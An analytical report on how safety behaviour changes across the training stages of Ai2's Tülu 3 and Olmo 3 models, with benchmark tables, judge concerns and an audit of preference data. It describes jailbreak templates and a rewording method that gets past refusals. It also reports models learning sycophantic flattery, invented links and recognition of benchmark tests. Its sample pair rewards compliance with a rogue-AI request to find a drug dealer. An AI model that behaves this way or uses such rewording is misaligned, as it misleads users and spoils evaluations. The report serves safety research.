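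Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data is generally "orthogonal" to the other datasets, meaning that it improves safety without much effect on other skills. The table supports this for the skills it covers, but mathematics and programming tests rarely contain anything a cautious model would refuse. Any loss of helpfulness is more likely to appear on medical, legal or security questions that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest comes closest to measuring this, but its result can't be seen separately in the safety average. The researchers report that contrasting prompts like those in CoCoNot helped keep the models from refusing harmless requests, which suggests that the loss would have been greater without them.

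The claim is also weaker for the effect of other training data on safety. When Ai2 removed WildChat instead of the safety data, the safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2. Training on ordinary conversations may therefore reduce safety slightly, although a two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. The later training stages provide much better evidence that training for other skills can reduce safety.

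### Safety scores after each stage

Ai2 reported the safety average after each stage for all three model sizes.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

All three models score highest on safety after SFT. DPO causes most of the later decline, although its training data has a higher share of safety prompts than the SFT data. RLVR lowers the score slightly further for the two smaller models and raises it for the largest. Ai2 later saw a similar pattern in Olmo 3.

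The safety data took the 8B model to 93.1 after SFT, as the first column shows, but later training lowered its score to 85.5. The 405B model never reached 93.1, so the SFT stage is the first place to look for improvements to it. The last column alone doesn't show this, because the three models finish within three points of each other and the 8B model finishes about ten points ahead of Meta's. A reader who had only those final scores might reasonably conclude that the safety data needs no improvement at 405B, or that 85.5 is the most it can achieve at 8B.

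The decline in the safety score isn't visible in the overall average, even when every stage is compared. On the Ai2 model card, the 8B model's average across twelve tests rises from 60.4 after SFT to 64.4 after DPO and 64.8 after RLVR. Safety is one of the twelve tests, so a 7.6-point drop there lowers the average by only about 0.6 points, and gains in other skills easily outweigh it.

Splitting the safety average into its six parts shows what the 8B model lost.

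| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.7 | −3.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 93.3 | +2.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.5 | −0.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 85.5 | −10.3 |
| Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 62.0 | −26.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 78.8 | −7.9 |

The finished model still refuses most plain harmful requests and is better balanced on XSTest, but it is less resistant to jailbreaks. The templates in Do Anything Now account for more than half of the fall in the average. A developer whose users mostly ask plain questions might accept this tradeoff, but one who expects deliberate attacks probably shouldn't. That developer might prefer to start from the SFT checkpoint, which is possible only because Ai2 released it.

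Parts of the recipe may explain the decline, though Ai2's results don't separate their effects. For DPO, a plausible cause is the missing harmlessness rating. A jailbreak template is a long list of instructions, so a judge that rates instruction-following but not harmlessness may reward the answer that obeys it. Another possible cause is the tens of thousands of prompts in Tülu 3's preference data that teach the model to follow precise instructions. A researcher could test the first explanation by having a judge rate the published safety pairs again with harmlessness included, then repeating DPO with the new labels.

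The RLVR objective may help explain why safety scores fell for the 8B and 70B models. It maximises reward minus a KL penalty, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model, but the reward is 10 if a program confirms the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The prompts for these two models are about 30,000 mathematics problems and requests with checkable instructions. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its DPO version, but training measures that distance only on these prompts, so neither the reward nor the penalty detects changes in how the model responds to jailbreaks. The 405B model was trained only on problems from the MATH dataset, with no instruction-following prompts. This may be why its safety score rose by 1.2 points instead of falling, but the model is also larger, and a rise of that size in a single run could be chance.

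### WildGuard as judge

Ai2 trained WildGuard on WildGuardMix to classify responses, and trained Tülu 3 on 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. WildGuardTest uses the dataset's test portion, with WildGuard as the judge. If Ai2's definition of harm has a gap, Tülu 3 may have the same gap, the test may lack prompts that would expose it, and WildGuard may miss it.

OpenAI's models also link WildGuard to Tülu 3. GPT-4 labelled much of the data used to train WildGuard to recognise refusals, and GPT-4o wrote many of the responses that Tülu 3 was trained on. WildGuard may therefore recognise Tülu 3's refusals more reliably than those of a model with a different style. This affects comparisons between developers most. Tülu 3's ten-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is probably real in part, since it is large and appears on tests that Ai2 didn't write, but its size depends on the judge.

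Comparing Tülu 3's training stages with each other is more reliable, because the same judge scores every stage. The judge's mistakes cancel out as long as the style of the responses stays the same. But DPO can change style, and WildGuard's developers knew that responses that give a warning and then help are hard to classify. If DPO produced more of these, the measured fall could be too large or too small. An outsider can check this by running the released checkpoints on the same prompts and having people read a few hundred responses.

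### No unseen safety test

Ai2 divided its tests into a development set, which it used to make decisions about the recipe, and an unseen set, which it held back until the recipe was finished. The unseen set covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. All six safety tests are in the development set, so the developers could see those scores while they chose data and settings.

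If a team tries 20 mixtures and keeps the one that scores best, some of its advantage will be luck on those particular tests, even if nobody cheats. The effect can be large. In instruction-following, the models scored far lower on a new set of checkable instructions that Ai2 wrote for the unseen set than on IFEval, the development test for the same skill. Safety scores might hold up better on unseen tests, because refusing depends less on the exact form of the request, but the Tülu 3 results are not enough to tell.

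HarmBench's prompts may also be unrealistic. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, another popular test, rely heavily on words and phrases with obvious negative meanings, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Real attackers rarely use such language. When the researchers reworded the requests to avoid it, models that had refused most of the originals answered most of the new versions.

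Golchin and Wetter also found many near-duplicates, especially in AdvBench, where over 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to another prompt. In HarmBench, 16% of the prompts had a close match at a looser threshold, but all 200 counted as distinct at the stricter threshold they used to choose prompts for their experiments.

The trigger words are the bigger concern for Tülu 3. HarmBench is one of its six safety tests and also supplies the requests for another, Do Anything Now, so a third of the safety average uses the same pool of requests. Golchin and Wetter didn't test Tülu 3, and its training on disguised requests from WildJailbreak may have made it less dependent on obvious wording than the ten models they did test. Its scores on jailbreak templates don't show whether this happened, because a template can disguise the purpose of a request while leaving the alarming words in place.

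They suspect that developers' training data has the same weakness, since the rewording worked on models from many companies, but they can't confirm this for closed models. With Tülu 3, a researcher can count the trigger words in the harmful and harmless training prompts, rewrite some of the harmful ones in neutral language, and retrain the model to see whether it becomes harder to fool. In the model card, Ai2 says that the models have "limited safety training" and warns that they can produce problematic output.

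### The cost of a rerun and the effect of chance

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, SFT would cost under $600 for the 8B model (32 GPUs for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours) and about $9,600 for the 70B model. These figures leave out DPO, RLVR, testing and failed attempts, but a university group could still afford to repeat the experiment without safety data at 8B. Training three models with safety data and three without it would take about 1,150 GPU-hours.

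Repeated runs are worth the money because scores vary with the seed. The three 70B runs with different seeds had overall averages from 70.0 to 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is as large as the gap between the finished 8B model and Meta's, and the spread on a single component, such as Do Anything Now, could be wider.

Ai2 used the best single SFT run at each size for its released models. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but if a developer publishes the best of three runs from the same recipe, a fourth run has a three-in-four chance of scoring lower, even if the replicator copies every step correctly. A replicator who gets 70.5 instead of 72.6 at 70B therefore has no reason to suspect an error. To judge whether a change to the safety data had an effect, replicators should compare the result with their own unmodified runs, not with Ai2's published score.

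## Safety training in Olmo 3

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 from scratch, released it in November 2025 and updated it to Olmo 3.1 that December. Its pretraining data, post-training data and checkpoints are all public, so anyone can study what the model learned before safety training began. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Tülu 3, because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. The two recipes are connected through OLMo 2, which built preference pairs the same way as Tülu 3. OLMo 2's finetuning data then became the starting point for part of Olmo 3's.

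Olmo 3 comes in 7B and 32B sizes. The Think models write out their reasoning, called a thinking trace, before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models, which are meant for research, are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Ai2 started the Instruct models' SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, because this raised an intermediate 7B model's average on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct models therefore go through two rounds of SFT with safety examples before DPO, while Think models go through one.

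### What is public before post-training

Ai2 trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, then on a "midtraining" mix of 100 billion tokens, and finally on long documents in a shorter stage. It released the text used at each stage, the larger pools that text came from, and the intermediate checkpoints. Midtraining is the obvious place to look for early safety behaviour because Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces there, so the "base" model has already been trained on examples of how an assistant behaves. Outsiders can search that mix for refusals and then test the checkpoints from before and after midtraining.

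The base model can also be rebuilt. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team repeated the 7B model's pretraining and midtraining on Google's own chips and matched the original on held-out measures. Ai2 is listed among the post's authors, so this isn't a wholly independent check, but it shows that the recipe works on different hardware and software.

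Few others could afford to repeat the full training of the 32B Think model. Ai2 needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and puts the cost at $2.75 million. Most researchers will read the data, test the checkpoints, or retrain only the later stages. Even those stages involve judgement that can't be written as code. Ai2 chose between candidate checkpoints partly with informal "vibe tests", and the final Think SFT model is a weighted merge of two runs with different learning rates.

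### Safety examples in Dolci

Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, takes its safety prompts from the same three datasets as Tülu 3.

| Source | Think SFT, 7B | Think SFT, 32B | Think DPO | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,227 | 9,549 | 927 | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 38,315 | 36,673 | 5,338 | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 40,002 | 5,616 | 49,965 | 12,431 |
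| All safety prompts | 89,642 | 86,224 | 11,881 | 110,295 | 26,671 |
| All prompts | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 200,000 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |
| Safety share | 4.0% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Safety prompts make up a much smaller share of the data in Olmo 3 than in Tülu 3, where they were about 12% of the SFT data and 15% of the preference data. For SFT, this is mainly because Ai2 added so much other data, including more than 750,000 mathematics examples for Think. The Instruct SFT data has almost as many safety prompts as Tülu 3's did.

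The reinforcement learning data has 104,869 prompts for Think and 171,950 for Instruct, in four categories: mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general chat. No category is for safety, but the chat category may include some safety prompts, because part of it (7,129 prompts for Think and 18,955 for Instruct) comes from Tülu 3's SFT mixture, where roughly one prompt in eight was for safety.

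Ai2 also tested whether safety data hurts other skills. It took a mix of 100,000 examples, added as many as 100,000 more from one category, and trained a model on the result. With safety data, the average on nine tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think experiment, but the average on eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in the Instruct experiment. The Instruct average was the lowest of all the mixes, and the model's HumanEval programming score dropped from 23.2 to 14.0.

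Tülu 3 found that safety data has little effect on other skills, and the drop in the programming score here looks worse. However, safety examples could make up half the data in this experiment, compared with a twentieth of the final Instruct mixture. Adding instruction-following data lowered the programming score almost as much, to 14.6, so the drop may simply be due to a smaller share of programming examples.

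### Reasoning traces for harmful requests

A Think model needs to learn the reasoning that comes before a refusal as well as the refusal itself. Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, write a reasoning trace and a final answer for each. Ai2 then removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other developers, or too many Chinese characters. It also removed traces that reflected Chinese political values.

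Ai2 also checked the answers for some kinds of data, running code against test cases and using programs to verify that responses followed precise instructions. Its main account of the filtering describes no equivalent check on whether R1 refused a harmful request, or whether the trace spelled out the harmful material before a refusal. R1 also isn't an obvious choice of safety teacher. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found weaker refusals in models of its class. An outsider could settle much of this by running a guard model over the roughly 90,000 published traces and answers, then reading a sample.

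The 7B Think data has 19% fewer safety prompts than Tülu 3. Much of the drop probably comes from filtering R1's output, since the Instruct data, which has no reasoning traces, keeps nearly all the prompts. If R1's responses to the hardest jailbreaks were often rambling or incomplete, the filters would have removed a disproportionate share of those prompts. Comparing the two public datasets would show whether this happened.

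Before training the 32B model, Ai2 removed another 14,552 examples in which the response identified the assistant as another model or the prompt was irrelevant, such as a request to generate a photo. CoCoNot lost 6.6% of its examples in this step, compared with 0.6% for the whole dataset. This may be unintended, because a filter for photo requests could easily remove CoCoNot examples that teach a model to admit what it can't do.

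### Delta learning

For Tülu 3's preference data, GPT-4o rated several answers to each prompt. Few open models publish their thinking traces, so Ai2 didn't have a varied enough set of models to repeat this for Olmo 3 Think. It instead used delta learning, which builds preference pairs from a stronger and a weaker model. For every prompt, Ai2 used Qwen3 32B's answer as the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one, without having a judge compare them.

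The idea is that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than the quality of either. Ai2 tested this on a 7B Think model that had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5. Ai2 suspects that these responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO on the same responses, paired with poor ones from a weaker model, instead raised the average to 72.9. SFT trains the model to copy everything about a response, including its flaws. DPO rewards what distinguishes the stronger model's response from the weaker model's, so flaws that both responses share largely cancel out.

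None of the ten tests measures safety, and the method can favor harmful responses. Suppose a prompt asks for a phishing email inside an elaborate piece of fiction. The large model follows the story and writes a convincing email, while the small one fails to follow it and replies that it can't help. The email is better written and fits the instructions, and it is the chosen response because it comes from the larger model. DPO can't separate the good writing from the compliance, because both distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

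How often this happens depends on how the two Qwen models behave. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 8B on harmful requests, with thinking switched on. The 0.6B model gave unsafe answers to 52.8% of them and the 8B model to 20.0%. Take 50% and 20% as rough figures for Ai2's pair, and assume that the two models fail independently:

| Chosen response (larger model) | Rejected response (smaller model) | Share of pairs |
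|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 40% |
| Safe | Safe | 40% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 10% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 10% |

On these figures, the pairs that teach caution outnumber those that teach compliance by four to one. If only the safety pairs mattered, delta learning should therefore make a model safer on plain harmful requests. But a fifth of the chosen responses to these requests are still unsafe, and the balance could be worse for jailbreaks that a small model is too weak to follow. The other 94% of the Think pairs also reward fuller and more capable answers, and a model may learn to answer harmful requests that way too. Independent researchers have since searched the published pairs for the examples that make models less safe.

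The Instruct preference data combines delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. When Ai2 updated the old judging method with better models, the results didn't improve, apparently because the answers were all good, so the pairs had little contrast. Ai2 then made sure that weak models contributed answers and always used the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one, which helped on general tests. But if the judge rates a refusal of a jailbreak lowest among the answers because it is unhelpful, the refusal always becomes the rejected response.

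Adding more safety prompts to the preference data wouldn't necessarily make the model safer. Ai2 found that adding more programming prompts to this data made the model worse at programming, because what the model learns depends on the contrast between the responses as well as the topic of the prompt.

### Ai2's own safety scores

Ai2 gives one overall safety score for each model, where higher is better.

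| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B (3.0) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Think 32B (3.1) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

Like Tülu 3, the 32B Instruct model scores highest after SFT and drops after DPO. The Think models start more than 20 points lower and improve at every stage.

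The biggest change in the table comes from reinforcement learning. To make Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 resumed the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using the same data. The safety score rose by 14.8 points, although the data has no safety category. In discussing the results, Ai2 concentrates on mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following, and describes most other benchmarks as largely unchanged.

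The reward for chat prompts may explain the rise. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Training makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. For chat prompts, the reward $r$ is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which in some cases compares the answer with a reference. If a harmful prompt from Tülu 3 is in the data with a refusal as its reference, refusals will tend to score above average. A few hundred such prompts, repeated over a long run, could make a large difference. Other possible explanations are that longer training improved the model's reasoning about disguised requests, or that the model began to finish more of its answers properly. Comparing the two released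 models' answers would be an easy first step towards telling these explanations apart.

The result also weakens one explanation for Tülu 3's loss of safety, that rewarding precise instruction-following makes a model more likely to obey jailbreaks. Olmo 3.1 Think gained 20 points on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, and its safety score from Ai2 also improved. Both gains came without a KL penalty, which Ai2 dropped for Olmo 3.

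Here are the final scores beside those of similar models, all from Ai2's tests:

| Olmo model | Safety score | Comparable models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 87.6 | OLMo 2 7B 91.1, Qwen3 8B 78.4, Granite 3.3 8B 74.3 |
| Instruct 32B (3.1) | 89.5 | Qwen3 VL 32B 85.8, OLMo 2 32B 84.2, Gemma 3 27B 68.8 |
| Think 7B | 70.7 | Qwen3 VL 8B 82.9, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 72.1, Qwen3 8B 68.3, OpenThinker3 7B 31.6 |
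| Think 32B (3.1) | 83.6 | K2-V2 70B 88.5, Qwen3 VL 32B 82.7, Qwen3 32B 69.0 |

The Instruct models score well on the safety tests, though the 7B version scores below its predecessor. If the tests still include the held-out portions of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, as Tülu 3's did, Ai2's models have an advantage because they were trained on the same style of prompt.

Olmo 3 has four unseen safety tests, up from none in Tülu 3: Toxigen, on toxic statements about minority groups; StrongReject, on harmful requests that a model should refuse; WMDP, on knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers; and BBQ, on social stereotypes. The tests measure very different things, so a model can refuse every harmful request and still rely on stereotypes, or know a lot of dangerous chemistry that it declines to share. Ai2's main results tables give only the overall safety score, not a model's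 score on each test.

### Twelve checkpoints tested by outsiders

In a November 2026 study, Latif and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. They took one answer to each request and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label it safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of final answers labeled unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
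|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brings by far the largest improvement. The base model gives unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, but it doesn't necessarily refuse the other 61%, because an answer also counts as safe if it rambles or contains nothing useful. Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the rate fell over two rounds of SFT, first to 8.9% and then to 3.0%.

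DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both tests. For Instruct, the rise on SORRY-Bench was only about ten answers. When Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same settings, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% instead of 3.0%, so the final Instruct model's 3.9% is no evidence of a lasting loss on that test. The evidence of a lasting loss is much stronger on AILuminate, where the SFT checkpoint's rate was 4.8% in the first run and 5.4% in the second, compared with 8.9% after DPO and 9.8% for the final model.

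Ai2's own scores instead rose after DPO for both 7B models, by 0.4 points for Instruct and 1.9 for Think. Both sets of results can be right. If Ai2's score gives credit for answering harmless prompts, as Tülu 3's did, a model that refuses less often overall can score higher even while answering more harmful requests. Latif and colleagues tested the Olmo models only on harmful requests, so their figures can't show whether DPO also reduced over-refusal. Running XSTest on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would help answer this and needs no training.

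The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which checks for any fulfilment of the request, gave a rate of 14.2% for the Instruct SFT checkpoint, nearly five times the rate with Claude as judge, and 34.6% for the final Think model. With either judge, though, SFT helps, DPO makes both branches worse, and Think is less safe than Instruct at every stage.

The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. In the body of their paper, Latif and colleagues warn against concluding from Olmo 3 that reasoning caused this difference, because the two branches differ in their data and training objectives. In the abstract, however, they come close to that conclusion when they write that more reasoning raised the unsafe rate "in all cases".

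Dolci supports this warning, because its Instruct and Think branches differ in both the amount of safety data and the teacher models. By the end of SFT, the 7B Instruct model has trained on about 200,000 safety examples and the Think model on about 90,000. The Instruct preference data also has more than twice as many safety prompts as the Think preference data. The safety answers for Think came from R1, while the Instruct data builds on an older mixture in which Ai2 replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1. Any of these differences could explain a gap of four or five points. A fairer test would give both branches the same number of safety prompts and the same teacher, and others have already begun to retrain models on altered versions of Dolci.

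Qwen3 provides better evidence about reasoning because its thinking mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found that unsafe rates were 1.7 to 9.1 points higher with thinking on at all four sizes they tested, although the difference for the largest model was borderline (p = 0.0535). This shows that turning thinking on can make models in this one family less safe, but it doesn't show how training a model to reason affects its safety.

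The other five checkpoints are RL-Zero models. They share a base model and a training method but learned from different prompts and rewards, and their results vary enormously:

| RL-Zero training data | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixture of all four | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

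General chat is the only kind of data that made the model clearly less safe than the base model on both tests. Its reward comes from a language model that scores answer quality, so a base model with no safety training probably learns to answer every request as fully as it can, including harmful ones. The low rate for instruction-following is harder to interpret. That model may have learned to satisfy formal constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, without giving much useful content, and the judge would count such answers as safe.

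### The next Olmo

Ai2 is working on a successor to Olmo 3, which may be much larger. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced new software for training models with as many as a trillion parameters or more, and called it "one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo". The software is built for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so take less compute to train than their size suggests. A model that large would still be far harder for a university group to retrain than Olmo 3 7B.

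On 30 November 2026, Ai2 said that its commitment to open research was unchanged and began a week of four releases, but it gave no date for the next Olmo. The first release, *Introducing Olmicro*, presents five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with intermediate checkpoints and training code. The models have had no post-training, so they offer no safety recipe to study, but testing one on them would take little compute.

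## Tracing unsafe behaviour to examples in Olmo 3's training data

In outside tests, DPO made Olmo 3 7B answer more harmful requests. The preference pairs that Ai2 used for DPO are public, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, searched them for the cause. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes two ways to predict from the pairs how DPO will change a model, and several ways to alter the result.

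The audit covers the Instruct preference data in Dolci, about 260,000 pairs. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has a commercial interest in good results, but other researchers can repeat the search on the same data.

### Turning responses into features

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents each concept with many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that re-expresses the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as an apology, a passage of scripture or a table.

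Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with SFT, then trained an SAE on one of the model's layers. The SAE has about 65,000 features, with roughly 128 active on any token. An SAE of this size tends to split one concept into many narrow features, so they grouped features that are often active together, which gave 814 groups. For example, one group might cover refusals and another religious discussion.

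The SAE accounts for 83% of the variation in the model's activations on the Dolci pairs. The audit can't detect any changes from DPO that lie in the other 17%.

### Two ways to search the pairs

Both of Goodfire's procedures compare one part of the dataset with the rest, because the simplest search, which would look across the whole dataset for features that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, can give ambiguous results. If refusals were more common in the chosen responses, for example, an auditor still wouldn't know whether the data favours refusing dangerous requests or refusing everything.

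A prompt-first search starts from a type of prompt, such as requests for fiction about crime. It selects the pairs whose prompts fit that type most strongly, then looks for response features that separate chosen from rejected responses more in those pairs than in others.

A response-first search starts from a type of response, such as refusals, and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or disfavour it. It first sorts the pairs into 512 groups, typically of about 400 pairs each, by the features that appear in either response. The sorting ignores which response was chosen, because otherwise pairs with the same preference would be grouped together by design, and finding that preference in the group would prove nothing.

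The response-first search scores each pair for the type of response in question. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens.

$$u_i=\frac{\text{features active in chosen}-\text{features active in rejected}}{\text{features of that type}},\qquad \Delta=\bar u_{\text{in}}-\bar u_{\text{out}}$$

The statistic $\Delta$ is the average score inside a group of pairs minus the average score outside it.

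As an invented example, suppose the refusal type has ten features and one group contains 400 pairs about crimes in fictional settings. In one pair, the chosen response complies and has one refusal feature active, while the rejected response refuses and has eight. The pair's score is (1 − 8)/10 = −0.7. If the average score is −0.30 in the group and +0.05 in the rest of the dataset, $\Delta$ is −0.35, which means the labels in this group discourage refusal far more than the labels elsewhere do.

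Subtracting the outside average removes patterns common to the whole dataset. For example, chosen responses may be longer, which gives every feature more chances to appear. A group of recipe requests that scored +0.05 for that reason alone would have a $\Delta$ of zero, so the auditor would not need to investigate it.

Comparing 814 types of feature across 512 groups of pairs gives more than 400,000 possible results, and some will look large by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and keep only results with the same sign in both halves, but a purely random result would pass that check about half the time. They also rank results by the smaller of the two half-sample effects, which protects better against flukes. Goodfire has put the groups and these checks in a public viewer that readers can browse without special hardware.

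### How well the predictions matched

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama model on the Dolci pairs with DPO. They then gave Dolci prompts to the model as it was before and after DPO, and measured how much each group of features had changed. Predictions from the response-first search accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes (an R² of 0.9), compared with 58% for the prompt-first search (0.58). The prompt-first search makes predictions about narrow kinds of prompt, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data (some 260 pairs), and so few examples may barely affect the model.

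An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts came from the training data and the same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements. The result shows that the search correctly identifies the main differences between chosen and rejected responses, and that DPO moves a model in that direction on similar prompts, but not how the model will behave on unfamiliar ones. Both figures also come from Llama, not Olmo.

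### Pairs that favour compliance

The response-first search found many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the research, gives an example in which the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer who can discreetly supply a certain substance. The chosen response accepts the role, and the rejected one declines.

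The finding fits how Ai2 built the data. A refusal can end up as the rejected response either through delta learning or because it was the lowest-rated answer.

Models trained on these pairs behave similarly. Before DPO, the model refused a request to describe an illegally modified gun for a thriller and suggested something else. After DPO, it tried to help.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested four models on safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and several kinds of jailbreak. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and two Olmo models on Dolci. The 70B Tülu 3 model was trained on its own preference data, so its results show whether the problem is specific to Dolci. In each cell below, the first figure is the average rate of harmful responses and the second is the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

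| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100.0% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

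Harmful responses became more common after DPO in all four models, with the largest increase in Tülu 3. But every model also answered more harmless requests, so part of the change is a drop in over-refusal. That drop makes up most of the change in Olmo 3 7B. The share of harmless prompts it answered rose by 8.4 points, while its rate of harmful responses rose by only 1.2 points, which could be chance in a single run. Its average score on five safety benchmarks fell by 4.4 points, from 87.4 to 83.0.

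This drop in over-refusal may be why Ai2's own safety score for the 7B Instruct model rose slightly after DPO, even though Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers.

### Behaviours nobody had thought to test

A developer would normally test for harmful compliance. The prompt-first search also found behaviours that few people would think to look for:

- **Invented links.** On sensitive topics, the model learned to add many more web links to its answers. Across 100 test prompts, the number of links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it, and almost all the links that the researchers inspected led to pages that don't exist.
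- **Flattery about physics.** When someone asks a confused question about quantum mechanics, the chosen response often opens with praise. One begins "You're absolutely right to be frustrated", while the rejected response goes straight to the definition of a photon.
- **Recognising tests.** The share of benchmark questions whose source the model could name rose from 8% to 25%.
- **Strange fan fiction.** One cluster consists of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen response writes the scene and the rejected response politely declines.

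The fish stories are mostly funny, but invented links could harm someone looking for help with a crisis. Ordinary tests miss problems like the flattery in the physics example. DPO made little overall difference on a broad set of sycophancy benchmarks, because the model already scored high before DPO and the new flattery appeared in response to only one kind of question. Recognising tests is a problem because a model that has learned about a benchmark may get a misleadingly high score on it.

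### Attempts to fix the problem

To find the pairs responsible for harmful compliance, Bhalla and colleagues used a "refusal direction", a simpler tool than the SAE. They computed it by subtracting the pre-DPO model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. The further a response's activations lie along this direction, the more the response resembles a refusal. They scored both responses in every pair this way.

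The most direct fix is to remove pairs where the rejected response looks much more like a refusal than the chosen one. The table shows the results of removing the top 5%, or about 13,000 pairs for Dolci.

Reward shaping keeps all the pairs but changes how strongly each one affects the model. It adds a term to the DPO loss for the pair's refusal scores $s_w$ and $s_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]+\lambda\,(s_w-s_l)\big)$$

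With a negative $\lambda$, the new term weakens training on pairs that favour compliance and strengthens it on pairs that favour refusal. DPO's update on a pair is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$, a factor that starts at 0.5 in ordinary training. Suppose $\lambda=-2$ and the chosen response complies, scoring 1.5 lower for refusal than the rejected one. The extra term is then +3, and the factor starts at about 0.05. If the chosen response instead refuses and scores 1.5 higher, the extra term is −3, and the factor starts at about 0.95.

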